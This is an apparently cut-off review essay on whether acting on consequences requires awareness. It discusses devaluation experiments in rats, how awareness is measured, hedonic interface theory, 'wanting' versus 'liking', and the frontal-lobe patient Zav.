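# Does acting on consequences require conscious awareness? Evidence from frontal lesions, anosognosia and skilled automatic behaviour

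## What acting on consequences means, and what awareness could be needed for

People and other animals learn to do something more or less often depending on what followed when they did it before. Psychologists call this learning instrumental conditioning. To find out whether this learning and the actions it produces require conscious awareness, researchers have studied patients with brain damage, laboratory animals, responses to cues flashed too briefly to see, and the skills of experts. Much of their disagreement comes from the wording of the question. "Acting on consequences" covers at least two kinds of behaviour, and a person engaged in either can be unaware of several different things.

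A commuter buys a cinnamon bun every morning at a kiosk by the station. One evening a bun makes her ill, and afterwards the thought of another disgusts her. The next morning she may walk past the kiosk, or she may join the queue before she remembers that she doesn't want a bun. Consequences have shaped her behaviour in both cases, because months of good buns established her route past the kiosk. But if she walks past, she is acting on what a bun is worth to her now, whereas if she queues, she is acting on what buns used to be worth to her.

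### Goal-directed action and habit

Walking past the kiosk is goal-directed action. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) sets two criteria for such action: the behaviour reflects knowledge of the relation between an action and its consequences, and the subject wants the outcome at the moment of choice. Queueing is habit, a learned response that a stimulus triggers and that persists for a time after its outcome has lost its value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) traces the standard account of habit to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the bond between a situation and the response made in it. The reward does not become part of the bond, so the bond contains no information about what the response is for. Here, "consequence-guided action" means both goal-directed action and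 habit.

Since a habit and a goal-directed action can look identical from outside, experimenters separate them mainly with a test called outcome devaluation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for one food, such as pellets, and pull a chain for another, such as sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of one food, then gives it both the lever and the chain, neither of which now delivers anything. A rat acting on its goals makes less use of the device that used to deliver that food. Bouton describes a harsher method, in which the rat eats pellets and is then made sick with an injection of lithium chloride. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they don't form an aversion.

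Researchers withhold food during the test so that the rat can't learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile by getting a nasty pellet after each press. A drop in pressing then has to come from combining two things the rat learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad.

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks the link between action and food. After training, pellets arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses. An animal that tracks what its pressing achieves will press less. In some versions, responding prevents the reward, and *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes the test this way.

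A small calculation shows what devaluation picks out. Suppose that each lever press earns food worth r = 1, and that the animal keeps a single stored value V for pressing. V starts at 0, and after each press the animal updates it:

V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the animal got and what it expected. One press brings V to 0.2, two bring it to 0.36, and after n presses it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.99 after 20 presses. If the experimenter then makes the food worthless while the animal is away from the lever, the rule can't change V until the animal presses again. V stays at about 0.99, and the animal goes to the lever as keenly as before. Another kind of agent stores no value for pressing. It calculates the value when needed, by multiplying the probability that a press brings food by the food's present worth. The result is 1 × 1 = 1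 before the devaluation and 1 × 0 = 0 immediately afterwards.

During the test, no food comes, so r is 0 and the stored value falls with each press, to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.51. It falls by the same amounts in a control animal that still likes the food, because that animal gets no food either. An animal that relies on stored value therefore slows down eventually, but devaluation doesn't change how fast. This is why experimenters compare the devalued and control conditions, since a decline in pressing proves little by itself. Dolan and Dayan call stored value "cached" and its use model-free control. Model-based control involves working out the value from an internal map of actions and outcomes. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and people in experiments usually show a mixture.

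Neither calculation refers to conscious experience. A rat that passes the devaluation test has some representation of the pellet and its current worth, but the test doesn't show whether the rat feels that worth. Habitual actions need not be unconscious either. Bouton links habits to reduced attention to one's own behaviour, and informally describes them as running without the goal "in mind". But the commuter in the queue sees the kiosk, feels the cold and could say where she is standing, even though the present value of a bun no longer controls her behaviour.

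Long training can turn goal-directed action into habit in animals, but Molinero and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to reproduce this shift in people, and their own contingency test did not detect it either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that some apparent successes may result from weak devaluation, because people who still partly want the outcome keep working for it and appear to be acting out of habit. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) report in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that a devaluation test gave different results from a test that changes which response is correct for a familiar stimulus. A claim that some human behaviour is habitual therefore needs nearly as much checking as a claim that it is unconscious.

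### Unaware of what?

The philosophers Shepherd and Bayne argue in *How to think about the functions of consciousness* that "Can X be done unconsciously?" is a bad question as it stands. They find three questions in it. Can a creature that is not conscious at all do X? Can a creature do X without being aware that it is doing so? Can it do X without being aware of the stimulus involved? A sleepwalker would bear on the first question, a driver lost in conversation on the second, and a viewer of a flashed picture on the third.

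For consequence-guided action the list has to be longer. The commuter could be unaware of any of the following.

| Unaware of | How it might happen at the kiosk | What she may still be aware of |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | A smell of baking turns her towards the kiosk and she never notices the smell | Where she is going, and that she wants a bun |
| The action | Her feet carry her into the queue while she talks on the phone | What the kiosk sells and whether she likes it |
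| The outcome | The sugar lifts her mood a little and the change escapes her | The purchase and the taste |
| The contingency | She goes more often on days when a green van is outside, and could not say that those are the days with fresh buns | The van, the buns, their freshness |
| The motive | She believes she goes for the food, and really goes for the warmth | Everything she does there |
| An error | She asks for the wrong bun and does not notice the slip | What she meant to order |
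| A deficit | Illness has dulled her sense of smell, and she blames a new recipe | That the buns have lost their flavour |

The rows are largely independent. A patient whose anosognosia leaves them unaware that they are paralysed is awake and may describe the room accurately. In experiments with masked cues, such as *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), pictures are shown so briefly between other patterns that participants do not consciously see them. The participants can still know that they are making choices and what they stand to win, so evidence that they missed the cue does not show that they were unaware of anything else.

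In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) identify five points at which awareness could fail between an event in the world and a person's choice: the event itself, the relation between cues and the event, the cues, the person's use of the cues, and the act of choosing. They remark that someone who misses a cue arguably also misses what it predicts. That seems right, but a person can also notice a cue without knowing what it predicts, as when a doctor sees a symptom plainly but has no idea that it predicts an illness.

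Researchers classify these failures differently. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 researchers set out to agree on methods, reserves the term "unconscious processing" for stimuli or features that people do not consciously perceive. It excludes cases in which people see the stimulus but do not realise how it affects their behaviour. Much of the literature on intuition and gambling concerns those cases, so two papers with "unconscious" in their titles may be about different subjects.

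### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest measure is free report, in which the experimenter asks people what they noticed or why they did what they did. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to take the rightmost pair and explained the choice by its quality. Nobody mentioned position, and people denied its influence when asked. They seemed unaware of the real reason for their choice, but Newell and Shanks, following an older criticism, disagree. The shoppers examined the pairs from left to right. If their rule was to prefer the current pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they would end up with the rightmost pair and would be truthful in citing quality. On this view, the experimenters asked about position when it was never part of the decision.

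Newell and Shanks want a measure of awareness to be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. A reliable measure does not shift with irrelevant pressures such as the wish to please the experimenter. The stockings interview lacked relevance. An immediate measure is taken during the behaviour or straight after it, before people forget. A sensitive one gives people the same cues for remembering as they had for acting. A measure that fails any of these criteria can make an aware person look unaware. For example, someone who learned that the left-hand deck of cards pays badly may well have nothing to say when asked a vague question about "strategies" twenty minutes later.

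Forced choice removes some of the vagueness. Participants have to say whether the hidden digit was above or below five, or whether the line tilted left or right, and guess if they must. Researchers call this an objective measure because the answers are right or wrong. A person who does no better than chance falls below the objective threshold. Subjective measures concern whether the person saw anything, how clearly, and how sure they are of their answer. Someone who reports no experience is below the subjective threshold, however accurate their guesses. Most of Stockart's group (78 per cent) prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps running from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear image. Others ask for confidence ratings, and still others use wagering, in which participants bet money on their last answer. The theory is that people who know they are right will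 bet high, though cautious people may still bet low.

The two thresholds rarely coincide. In the 1880s Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on the finger and judged them better than chance even when they had zero confidence. *New methods, old questions* (2025) treats this as the classic use of a subjective threshold. In later work with briefly flashed shapes, discussed in *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* (2023), ratings on an awareness scale lagged behind accuracy as the shapes stayed on screen for longer, and so did confidence and wagers.

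Part of the gap comes from how willing people are to say "I saw it". Signal detection theory separates that willingness from sensitivity, written d′, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average internal signals that a picture and a blank produce. Two viewers with the same d′ of 1 can give very different reports. If one says "seen" whenever the signal passes the midpoint between the two averages, that viewer reports seeing 69 per cent of the pictures and 31 per cent of the blanks. If the other says "seen" only when the signal is at least two standard deviations above the average for a blank, those figures fall to 16 and 2 per cent. Judged by reports alone, the second viewer missed 84 per cent of the pictures, although both viewers had the same information. Stockart and colleagues call this the criterion problem, which is why they want subjective and objective measures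 side by side.

Objective tests of awareness also have a weakness, because experimenters tend to run too few trials. Stockart and colleagues report that 12 studies used an average of about 82 trials to test awareness and 335 to test the behaviour that was supposed to be unconscious. Suppose a participant sees just enough to answer 55 per cent of the questions correctly. With 82 trials, a standard one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would show that this person was better than chance less than a quarter of the time, compared with about half the time with 335 trials. A score that is not significantly above chance is therefore weak evidence that a participant saw nothing.

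Selecting the unaware participants after testing makes the problem worse, because some of those who scored at chance on the awareness measure were aware but unlucky. Their bad luck does not carry over to the learning measure, where their awareness still helps them, and the experimenter mistakes the result for learning without awareness. This is called regression to the mean. Stockart and colleagues ask anyone who selects participants or trials in this way to show that regression to the mean does not explain the finding.

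Experimenters can also err in the other direction. To get everyone down to chance, they may degrade the stimulus until there is nothing left to process, consciously or unconsciously. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024) raises the concern that correct guesses may themselves draw on unconscious processing, in which case scoring above chance does not prove awareness. When a person guesses well but reports nothing, Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, sees no theory-neutral way to decide between unconscious processing and faint experience that went unreported. Stockart's group concedes that the matter is partly theoretical. Better tests can still rule out many bad claims of unawareness, particularly those based on a hurried interview.

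### What a dissociation can establish

Most of the evidence consists of dissociations, in which one ability is absent while another remains. Shepherd and Bayne discuss an experiment in which Timo Stein and Marius Peelen flashed a face for 8 milliseconds and then covered it with a mask. Viewers could not tell whether the face had been upright or upside down, but they were better at saying which side of the screen it had appeared on when it was upright.

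If a behaviour survives when awareness of something is gone, then the behaviour did not need that awareness, at least in that person on that occasion. This inference holds only if the awareness is really gone, which a weak test can fail to establish, and if the surviving behaviour is the one under discussion. For example, a patient who keeps an old habit has not shown that goal-directed action survives.

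Some researchers avoid having to prove total unawareness by looking for a double dissociation, in which one change affects behaviour and awareness in opposite directions. With certain masks, lengthening the interval between a picture and the mask that follows it makes the picture harder to see but strengthens its effect on the response. Conscious perception can hardly be the sole cause of an effect that grows as that perception weakens. Critics reply that models with a single underlying process can sometimes produce the same pattern, and Stockart and colleagues add that researchers have so far found it mostly with simple stimuli.

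In some dissociations the reverse happens, and people keep the knowledge but lose the behaviour. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019) reports that patients' behaviour did not match what they knew about the link between action and outcome. Such a case shows that awareness of the contingency is not enough to produce the appropriate action. It does not show whether that awareness is needed, and writers on frontal lobe damage have not always distinguished these two conclusions.

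How much any of this matters depends on the claim being made. The most modest claim is that awareness normally accompanies action guided by consequences. Surveys of ordinary behaviour are relevant to that claim, and a few unusual exceptions would not refute it. A stronger claim is that humans need awareness to act on consequences. One sound counterexample would refute that, while repeated failures to find unconscious learning could only make it more plausible. Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the decision-making research they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the mind's architecture makes it likely that people will sometimes be unable to report what they know.

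The strongest claim is that any possible agent would need awareness to act on consequences. It entails that humans need awareness, so a human counterexample would refute both claims. Evidence that humans need awareness would not show that every agent does, because humans might need it only because of how their brains happen to work. The stronger claim already looks false for the simplest consequence-guided behaviour, since a pocket calculator can run the update rule given earlier and nobody thinks it is aware. Defenders of the claim would have to say what a real agent has that the calculator lacks, without making awareness part of the definition.

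The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, the availability of information for report, reasoning and flexible behaviour. "Flexible action requires awareness" is close to true by definition if "awareness" means access, but it is a substantive claim that could be false if "awareness" means experience. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, hold that a conscious state needs both the right kind of content and access to it. They add that all the useful functions associated with consciousness may come from access, in which case a system without experiences, such as an artificial intelligence, might perform them.

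### Why "is it necessary?" can be the wrong question

Shepherd and Bayne think the search for what consciousness is necessary for has misled the field. Awareness may speed up an ability, refine it or interfere with it, and a researcher looking only for strict requirements will miss these effects. Awareness may also be involved in most uses of an ability but not all, so a single unconscious case is weak evidence about how the ability usually works. And something can be necessary but explain very little. A car needs a working starter to reach 180 miles per hour, but its engine and aerodynamics explain how it goes so fast.

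Shepherd and Bayne also reject two assumptions that often go unstated. The first is that consciousness does the same job in every kind of system. Just as the same petrol has different effects in different vehicles, consciousness could be indispensable to an ability in humans and irrelevant to it in a creature built differently. A claim about humans therefore may not hold for every agent. The second is that every conscious state does the same job. Feeling disgust at a bun, seeing the kiosk and noticing one's own mistake are different states, and there is no reason to expect them to contribute to action in the same way. They want researchers to study one ability and one aspect of consciousness at a time, and to measure how that aspect affects the ability.

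This is good advice for studying what awareness does, but whether awareness is necessary still matters when inferring awareness from behaviour. If goal-directed learning can happen without felt liking or disliking, passing a devaluation test does not show that a fish feels anything. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of research on fish pain, quotes a cautious suggestion by Paul and colleagues that goal-directed learning may require consciously experienced affect. The review contrasts this with an experiment in which unseen pictures of pizza or pie changed how people who were already full responded for food. But those people were following instructions, and the review concluded that it was still unknown whether unseen incentives could do the same for a response learned from scratch.

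## Rats and devalued food: must an outcome be felt to be valued?

The argument that goal-directed action depends on felt pleasure or disgust rests in large part on experiments on rats by Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues. The early experiments showed that rats know what they are pressing a lever for. Later ones showed that a rat that has acquired an aversion to a food will often keep working for it until it tastes the food again. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that a rat has to feel disgust before the disgust can change what it pursues. The experiments have held up fairly well, but that conclusion goes well beyond what they showed.

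### What the rat knows about the lever

On Thorndike's account, a rat at a lever has no information about what the lever delivers. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

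The free food makes the result convincing. Rats in both groups had an aversion to something they had eaten during the experiment, so sickness in general can't explain the difference. A dislike of the place is also unlikely to explain it, because in one of the two experiments the foods alternated within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had evidently learned which food pressing produced.

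Rats in such experiments often keep pressing the lever a little for the devalued food. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, warn against treating this remaining pressing as habit, since the animal may be checking whether the lever still gives nothing.

Adams and Dickinson paired the food with illness several times, so from the second pairing onwards the rats were tasting food that had already made them ill. Their results therefore could not show whether the illness alone had lowered the food's value or whether the rats had to taste the food again before its value fell.

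### Tasting it again

Dickinson had come across the same puzzle on holiday. Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Hedonics*, describe how he got thirsty in Palermo, tried watermelon for the first time at a market and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was very sick. A couple of days later he went back to the market for more melon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw the slices but ignored it, then took a bite and found the melon disgusting. Aversions form more readily to new flavours than to familiar ones, so the sickness caused by the wine had given him an aversion to the melon. He already had this aversion on his way to the market, but he still wanted watermelon.

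Balleine and Dickinson gave rats a similar experience in 1991. Thirsty rats learned in one session to press a lever for a sugar solution. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, some straight away and others after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. Before the test, some rats tasted the solution again, away from the lever, and others got only water.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the design separated two accounts of how illness lowers a food's value. If the sugar had become a signal for sickness, one pairing with illness should have been enough to reduce pressing. If the rats had to discover the change by consuming the sugar, the pairing should have had no effect until they tasted it again. The second account was right. Rats that had the aversion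 but had not re-tasted the sugar pressed as readily as rats without the aversion, and they stopped as soon as pressing produced the sugar solution.

Hunger works in much the same way. In 1992 Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for an unfamiliar food and then made them hungry. The rats pressed no faster unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing as fast unless they had previously eaten the food while full. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

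Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, show the effect for thirst. Some of their rats first drank a flavoured solution after 22.5 hours without water, and others drank it when they had free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they were not thirsty. In the test, which gave no reward, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the solution again, thirsty rats with and without that experience both worked hard for it, so the inexperienced rats had been thirsty enough and did find the drink rewarding. Each group had only seven rats, but the result matches an earlier one by Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, in which rats went from very thirsty to less thirsty.

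In a second experiment, each rat had two levers, one for each of two solutions. It had drunk one solution when thirsty and the other when not. When tested thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the solution they had drunk when thirsty. General excitement at being back in the box would have raised pressing on both levers equally.

### From tasting to feeling

Dickinson and Balleine use these results to argue for what they call hedonic interface theory. Their reasoning runs as follows.

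1. Two systems control a rat's behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits. The other works from beliefs about what actions bring about and from stored values for those outcomes.
2. Hunger, thirst and poisoning act directly on the reflexes. They don't act directly on the stored values, which is why a rat will work for a drink that it is about to reject.
3. Something has to connect the two systems, or the animal would pursue goals that had nothing to do with its bodily needs.
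4. When the rat tastes the sugar again, it consciously perceives the sugar and at the same time feels the nausea that its reflexes produce.
5. Because the nausea feels bad, the rat lowers the value of what it is tasting. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings exist to make this connection.

Brain studies support the claim that there are two systems. Rats with damage to the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex learn to press a lever for food at a normal rate, but devaluing the food afterwards does not change how much they press. Very long training can make healthy rats insensitive to devaluation too. Coutureau and Killcross found that temporarily inactivating a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, made such overtrained rats sensitive to it again. The response, the box and the hunger had not changed, so the rats had apparently kept their knowledge of the outcome while something else controlled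 their pressing.

Dickinson and Balleine also have evidence that the rat's reaction during re-tasting matters. If nausea lowers the sugar's value, a drug that prevents nausea should preserve that value. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for a salt solution, and then became ill. They tasted both solutions again, one of them under ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. Given a choice later, they worked more for the solution they had re-tasted under the drug. Increasing a rat's favourable reaction to a food also seems to raise the food's value. Rats pressed more in a later test if they had eaten the food under midazolam, a sedative that increases such reactions.

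Ondansetron had no such effect when the rats received it just before the choice test. Dickinson and Balleine infer that the value of a goal, once set, is purely cognitive, and that a rat can avoid the sugar without feeling queasy at the thought of it. In their theory, feeling sets the value when the rat tastes the sugar, and the rat need not feel anything when it later chooses. Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds instead that bodily reactions guide the choice as it is made.

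### Does the rat have to re-encounter the food?

An outcome does not always have to be felt to be valued. Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness a single time. The rats did less of whichever action had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it since.

Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. In their apparatus, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Devaluation reduced pushing at once, but pressing changed only after the rats had re-tasted the food. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing was the rat's last action before reaching the food. To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order to get sugar. A single bout of illness reduced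 the second action but did not affect the first. In a further experiment, re-tasting the sugar reduced the first action and had no additional effect on the second.

Other findings also complicate the rule. Steven Byrnes notes in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that incentive learning seemed unnecessary when experimenters used a weaker sugar solution. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to the weaker solution tasting like ordinary water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

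Salt provides the most striking exception. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, very salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats came to avoid the lever. They then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went eagerly towards it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. This shows that a bodily need can transform an animal's reaction to something before the animal finds out how that thing now tastes. It does not show that a goal-directed action can change in the same way, because the rats were responding to a signal and approaching the lever earned them nothing. Dickinson and Balleine's claim therefore has to be limited to actions at some distance from the outcome.

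### Does the rat have to feel anything?

Even for those actions, the results show only that the rat needs contact with the food. Feeling is one thing that contact might provide, and information is another. A few lines of arithmetic can reproduce the main results without it. Suppose that an animal believes that pressing always brings sugar, and has a stored value U for sugar, which starts at 1. It also has a taste reflex that produces a signal s whenever sugar touches the tongue. Illness changes s from 1 to −1, but the animal can update U only when it tastes the sugar:

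U ← U + 0.8(s − U)

Until the animal re-tastes the sugar, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1, and it presses. One taste lowers U to 1 + 0.8(−1 − 1) = −0.6. Pressing is now worth −0.6 and the animal stops, even though it has not touched the lever since it was ill. If a drug keeps s at 1 during the re-tasting, U stays at 1 and the animal keeps pressing. The drug has no effect during the test, because the animal tastes no sugar then and relies on U.

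As with the earlier calculations, nothing in this account represents an experience. Any system with the model-based mechanisms that Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe can pass the devaluation test, and if its values for outcomes change only when it encounters them, it will also show incentive learning. Byrnes thinks something similar happens in real rats. In his account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the information that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat, while learned circuits elsewhere predict that sugar water is coming. Nothing connects the two until the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty.

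Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have connected needs to goals with an unconscious device, like the sensor in a factory that converts the pressure in a vessel into a number its control program can use. They think evolution used conscious experience instead, by a process they call "mysterious". Their main reason is that feelings would otherwise have no function. The theory has some appeal because it is hard to believe that disgust does nothing. But finding a useful function for feelings is not evidence that they serve it in rats, and the re-tasting results fit both conscious experience and an unconscious device.

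The drug experiments don't settle the question either. Ondansetron and midazolam alter a rat's visible reactions to tastes, and the theory assumes that those reactions give rise to feelings. But *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* points out that mammals whose cerebrum has been removed also react with apparent emotion, and assumes that such animals feel nothing. A drug that changes the reaction may well change the feeling too, but the experiments cannot show which change alters the food's value.

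Later work on the brain's opioid receptors poses a more direct problem for the theory. Hunger normally makes food more palatable to rats, judging by how they lick it, and rats that eat while hungry also come to work harder for the food. Opioid receptors in certain "hedonic hotspots" were necessary for the increase in palatability but not for the increase in work. The food could therefore gain value as a goal without the usual increase in the rats' pleasure reactions. A defender of the theory could reply that the rats felt a pleasure that did not show in their licking. That may be true, but it would weaken the case for inferring a rat's feelings from its reactions, on which the drug evidence depends.

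### Learning as a sign of consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect learning with consciousness in another way, in a proposal they have also developed with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. They propose that if an animal is capable of unlimited associative learning, its ancestors had crossed from unconscious to conscious life. Unlimited associative learning is an open-ended ability to learn about combinations of features and actions. A bee with this ability might learn that a blue disc smelling of lavender holds nectar, although neither blue discs nor lavender predicts nectar alone. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), *Consciousness*, says the ability also lets an animal pursue goals according to whichever bodily need is most pressing. They date the first signs of consciousness to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago.

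A test can be a useful sign of consciousness even if some learning is unconscious. A bee that passed the test might be conscious and still learn about some flowers without being aware of what it was learning. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) judge that all the abilities on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list, which include working memory, selective attention and the re-evaluation of stored information, are probably necessary for consciousness. If so, an animal without them is not conscious. But to conclude that an animal with them is conscious, one would have to show that together they are sufficient, or that evolution never produced them without consciousness.

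Moncoucy and colleagues also have a broader theory. No animal can tell directly whether something will help it survive and reproduce, so they propose that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as approximate signals of this. We pull a hand away from a hot stove before we feel any pain, but they argue that without the pain we would not learn why stoves are worth avoiding. They cite pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people can tell where they are injured but don't care, and may not try to protect themselves. These patients suggest that detecting damage is not enough to motivate action. But they have lost the whole evaluation of the damage as bad, so their condition can't show whether that evaluation has to be conscious to work.

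Ginsburg and Jablonka count instrumental learning as a sign of consciousness only when it involves compounds, such as the bee's scented disc. Moncoucy and colleagues also count learned responses to a single feature, and they say that Dickinson and Balleine's hedonic interface theory excludes instrumental learning altogether. That is a strange reading, because Dickinson and Balleine attribute habit learning to unconscious processes but give feeling a central part in goal-directed action.

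Moncoucy and colleagues' main evidence is a series of experiments by Lina Skora and colleagues, in which people failed to learn from cues they could not consciously see. Moncoucy and colleagues conjecture that this is because rewards have to be felt to be used fully in controlling more complex behaviour. But Skora's participants were unaware of the cue, and their failure to learn about a shape they never saw does not imply that they have to feel the reward.

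They also doubt Dickinson and Balleine's claim that stored goal values are free of feeling, although ondansetron's failure to affect the rats' choices is some evidence for it. They contrast sentient animals with simple reinforcement learners, which can maximise a reward but, in their view, don't care about it. Still, they accept that the functions they describe could logically exist without experience, but think evolution did not produce them that way.

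### Wanting without felt liking

Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into parts that usually occur together. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting" is the pull that a reward or its signals exert on behaviour. They put both words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from everyday wanting, which involves an explicit goal and a feeling of desire.

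Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, review experiments in which wanting changes without a matching change in liking. Rats eat more when their lateral hypothalamus is electrically stimulated, but their faces show more signs of aversion to the taste. Mice bred to have extra dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, run more eagerly for sugar but don't seem to enjoy it more. Mice with almost no dopamine will starve with food all around them, yet they show normal pleasure reactions if someone feeds them.

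A study of cocaine users by Fischman and Foltin bears more directly on awareness. Participants could choose between injections of cocaine and saline. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, they chose cocaine more often, but they reported no more effect from it than from saline and believed they had sampled the two equally. They seem to have been unaware of both the drug's effect and their preference for it. If so, an outcome can influence what people do without their feeling it. However, the participants had long experience of larger doses that they did feel, and they might not have reported a very faint effect. The study also had no devaluation test, so the choices may have been habitual.

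In other experiments, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see, then offered them a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones, but the feelings they reported did not change. The unseen faces altered the appeal of the drink, but they were not an outcome of anything the participants had done. Anselme and Robinson acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated a double dissociation between the unconscious processes and conscious wanting and liking.

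Dickinson and Balleine reply that "wanting" belongs to habits and the influence of cues, whereas their own theory concerns goal-directed action. Some evidence supports this division. Reward cues affect rats' responding more as training makes the responding less sensitive to devaluation, and repeated doses of a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors both strengthen this effect and speed up habit formation. If they are right, the research on "wanting" shows that some consequence-guided action can occur without felt liking, but leaves open whether goal-directed action can.

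They also object that Berridge and Robinson's theory gives liking no function. But liking could set the values of goals, much as Dickinson and Balleine suggest, without being conscious. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, adopt the idea that pleasure connects sensation to goal-directed action, and define pleasure as a "liking" reaction, whether or not the animal consciously feels it.

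## Frontal patients who know the rule or the mistake and do not act on it

In September 1962, investigators at a neurosurgical hospital in Moscow examined Zav., a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on the front of her brain. They asked her to shake hands three times, and she went on well past three. When they asked what she was supposed to do, she answered correctly, then made the same mistake again. She could tell the investigators what she knew, but it often had little to do with what she did.

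### Patient Zav.

Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal Arachnoidal Endothelioma*, describe 17 short demonstrations at the bedside of a patient, Zav. She knew where she was and what day it was. She could close her eyes or point to her nose on request, and she copied single hand positions easily if the investigator paused for about 15 seconds between them. She had trouble when she had to do two things in a row, or when the correct response differed from what she had just seen or heard. For example, she tapped once when the investigator tapped once and wanted two taps back, and she pointed a finger when he pointed a finger and wanted a fist. On one attempt she raised her finger while saying that she would raise her fist.

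In another task she had to lay out checkers in a repeating pattern of one black and then two white. She repeated the rule correctly but laid out something else, such as alternating pairs. Naming the colours aloud as she went didn't help, and neither did a written list. She succeeded only when the investigators wrote the word "black" in black and "white" in white, so that she could copy the colours directly.

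To check whether Zav. could take in the instructions, the investigators laid out between two and twelve patterns and asked her to name each one and then choose the one they had told her to remember. She did this quickly, and the number of patterns made no difference. Luria and colleagues therefore looked for the fault in what happened after she acted. They argued that the success or failure of an action normally affects the next one, and that this process had broken down in her. They called the missing ability error utilisation, which means changing the next response because of a mistake. They suspected that its loss was connected with her unusually weak bodily reactions to new sounds, part of what physiologists call the orienting response.

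In these demonstrations, Zav. clearly failed to follow rules that she could state, but it is much less clear whether she recognised her mistakes. Luria and colleagues write that she often did, but that in the checkers task she almost never could. When the investigator showed a finger and she wrongly showed one too, she usually called her response correct, apparently because she was comparing her hand with the investigator's and not with the instruction. She judged another person's mistakes somewhat better, but the investigators called that result inconclusive and could not repeat the test because her condition was getting worse.

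The handshake is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zav. had a stiff, weak right side, and Luria and colleagues point out that tumours near the motor areas can make a grip hard to release. The finger and fist task avoids this problem because she could make both shapes.

When she recalled the tapping rule, she was doing more than echoing it. The investigator had said "When I tap once, you tap twice", and she reported it with the pronouns reversed, as someone who had understood it would. This matters because her other responses might raise doubts about whether she understood the rules she recited. She echoed many of the questions put to her, and she got stuck on answers. After correctly giving "white" as the opposite of "black", she also gave it as the opposite of "high".

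Consequences still had some influence on her. After long training in which the investigator reinforced each correct response, she learned to answer one tap with two. When the investigators moved her hand to make a tap each time she saw a cross, she soon began to tap by herself. Tiredness or a change of task undid both gains.

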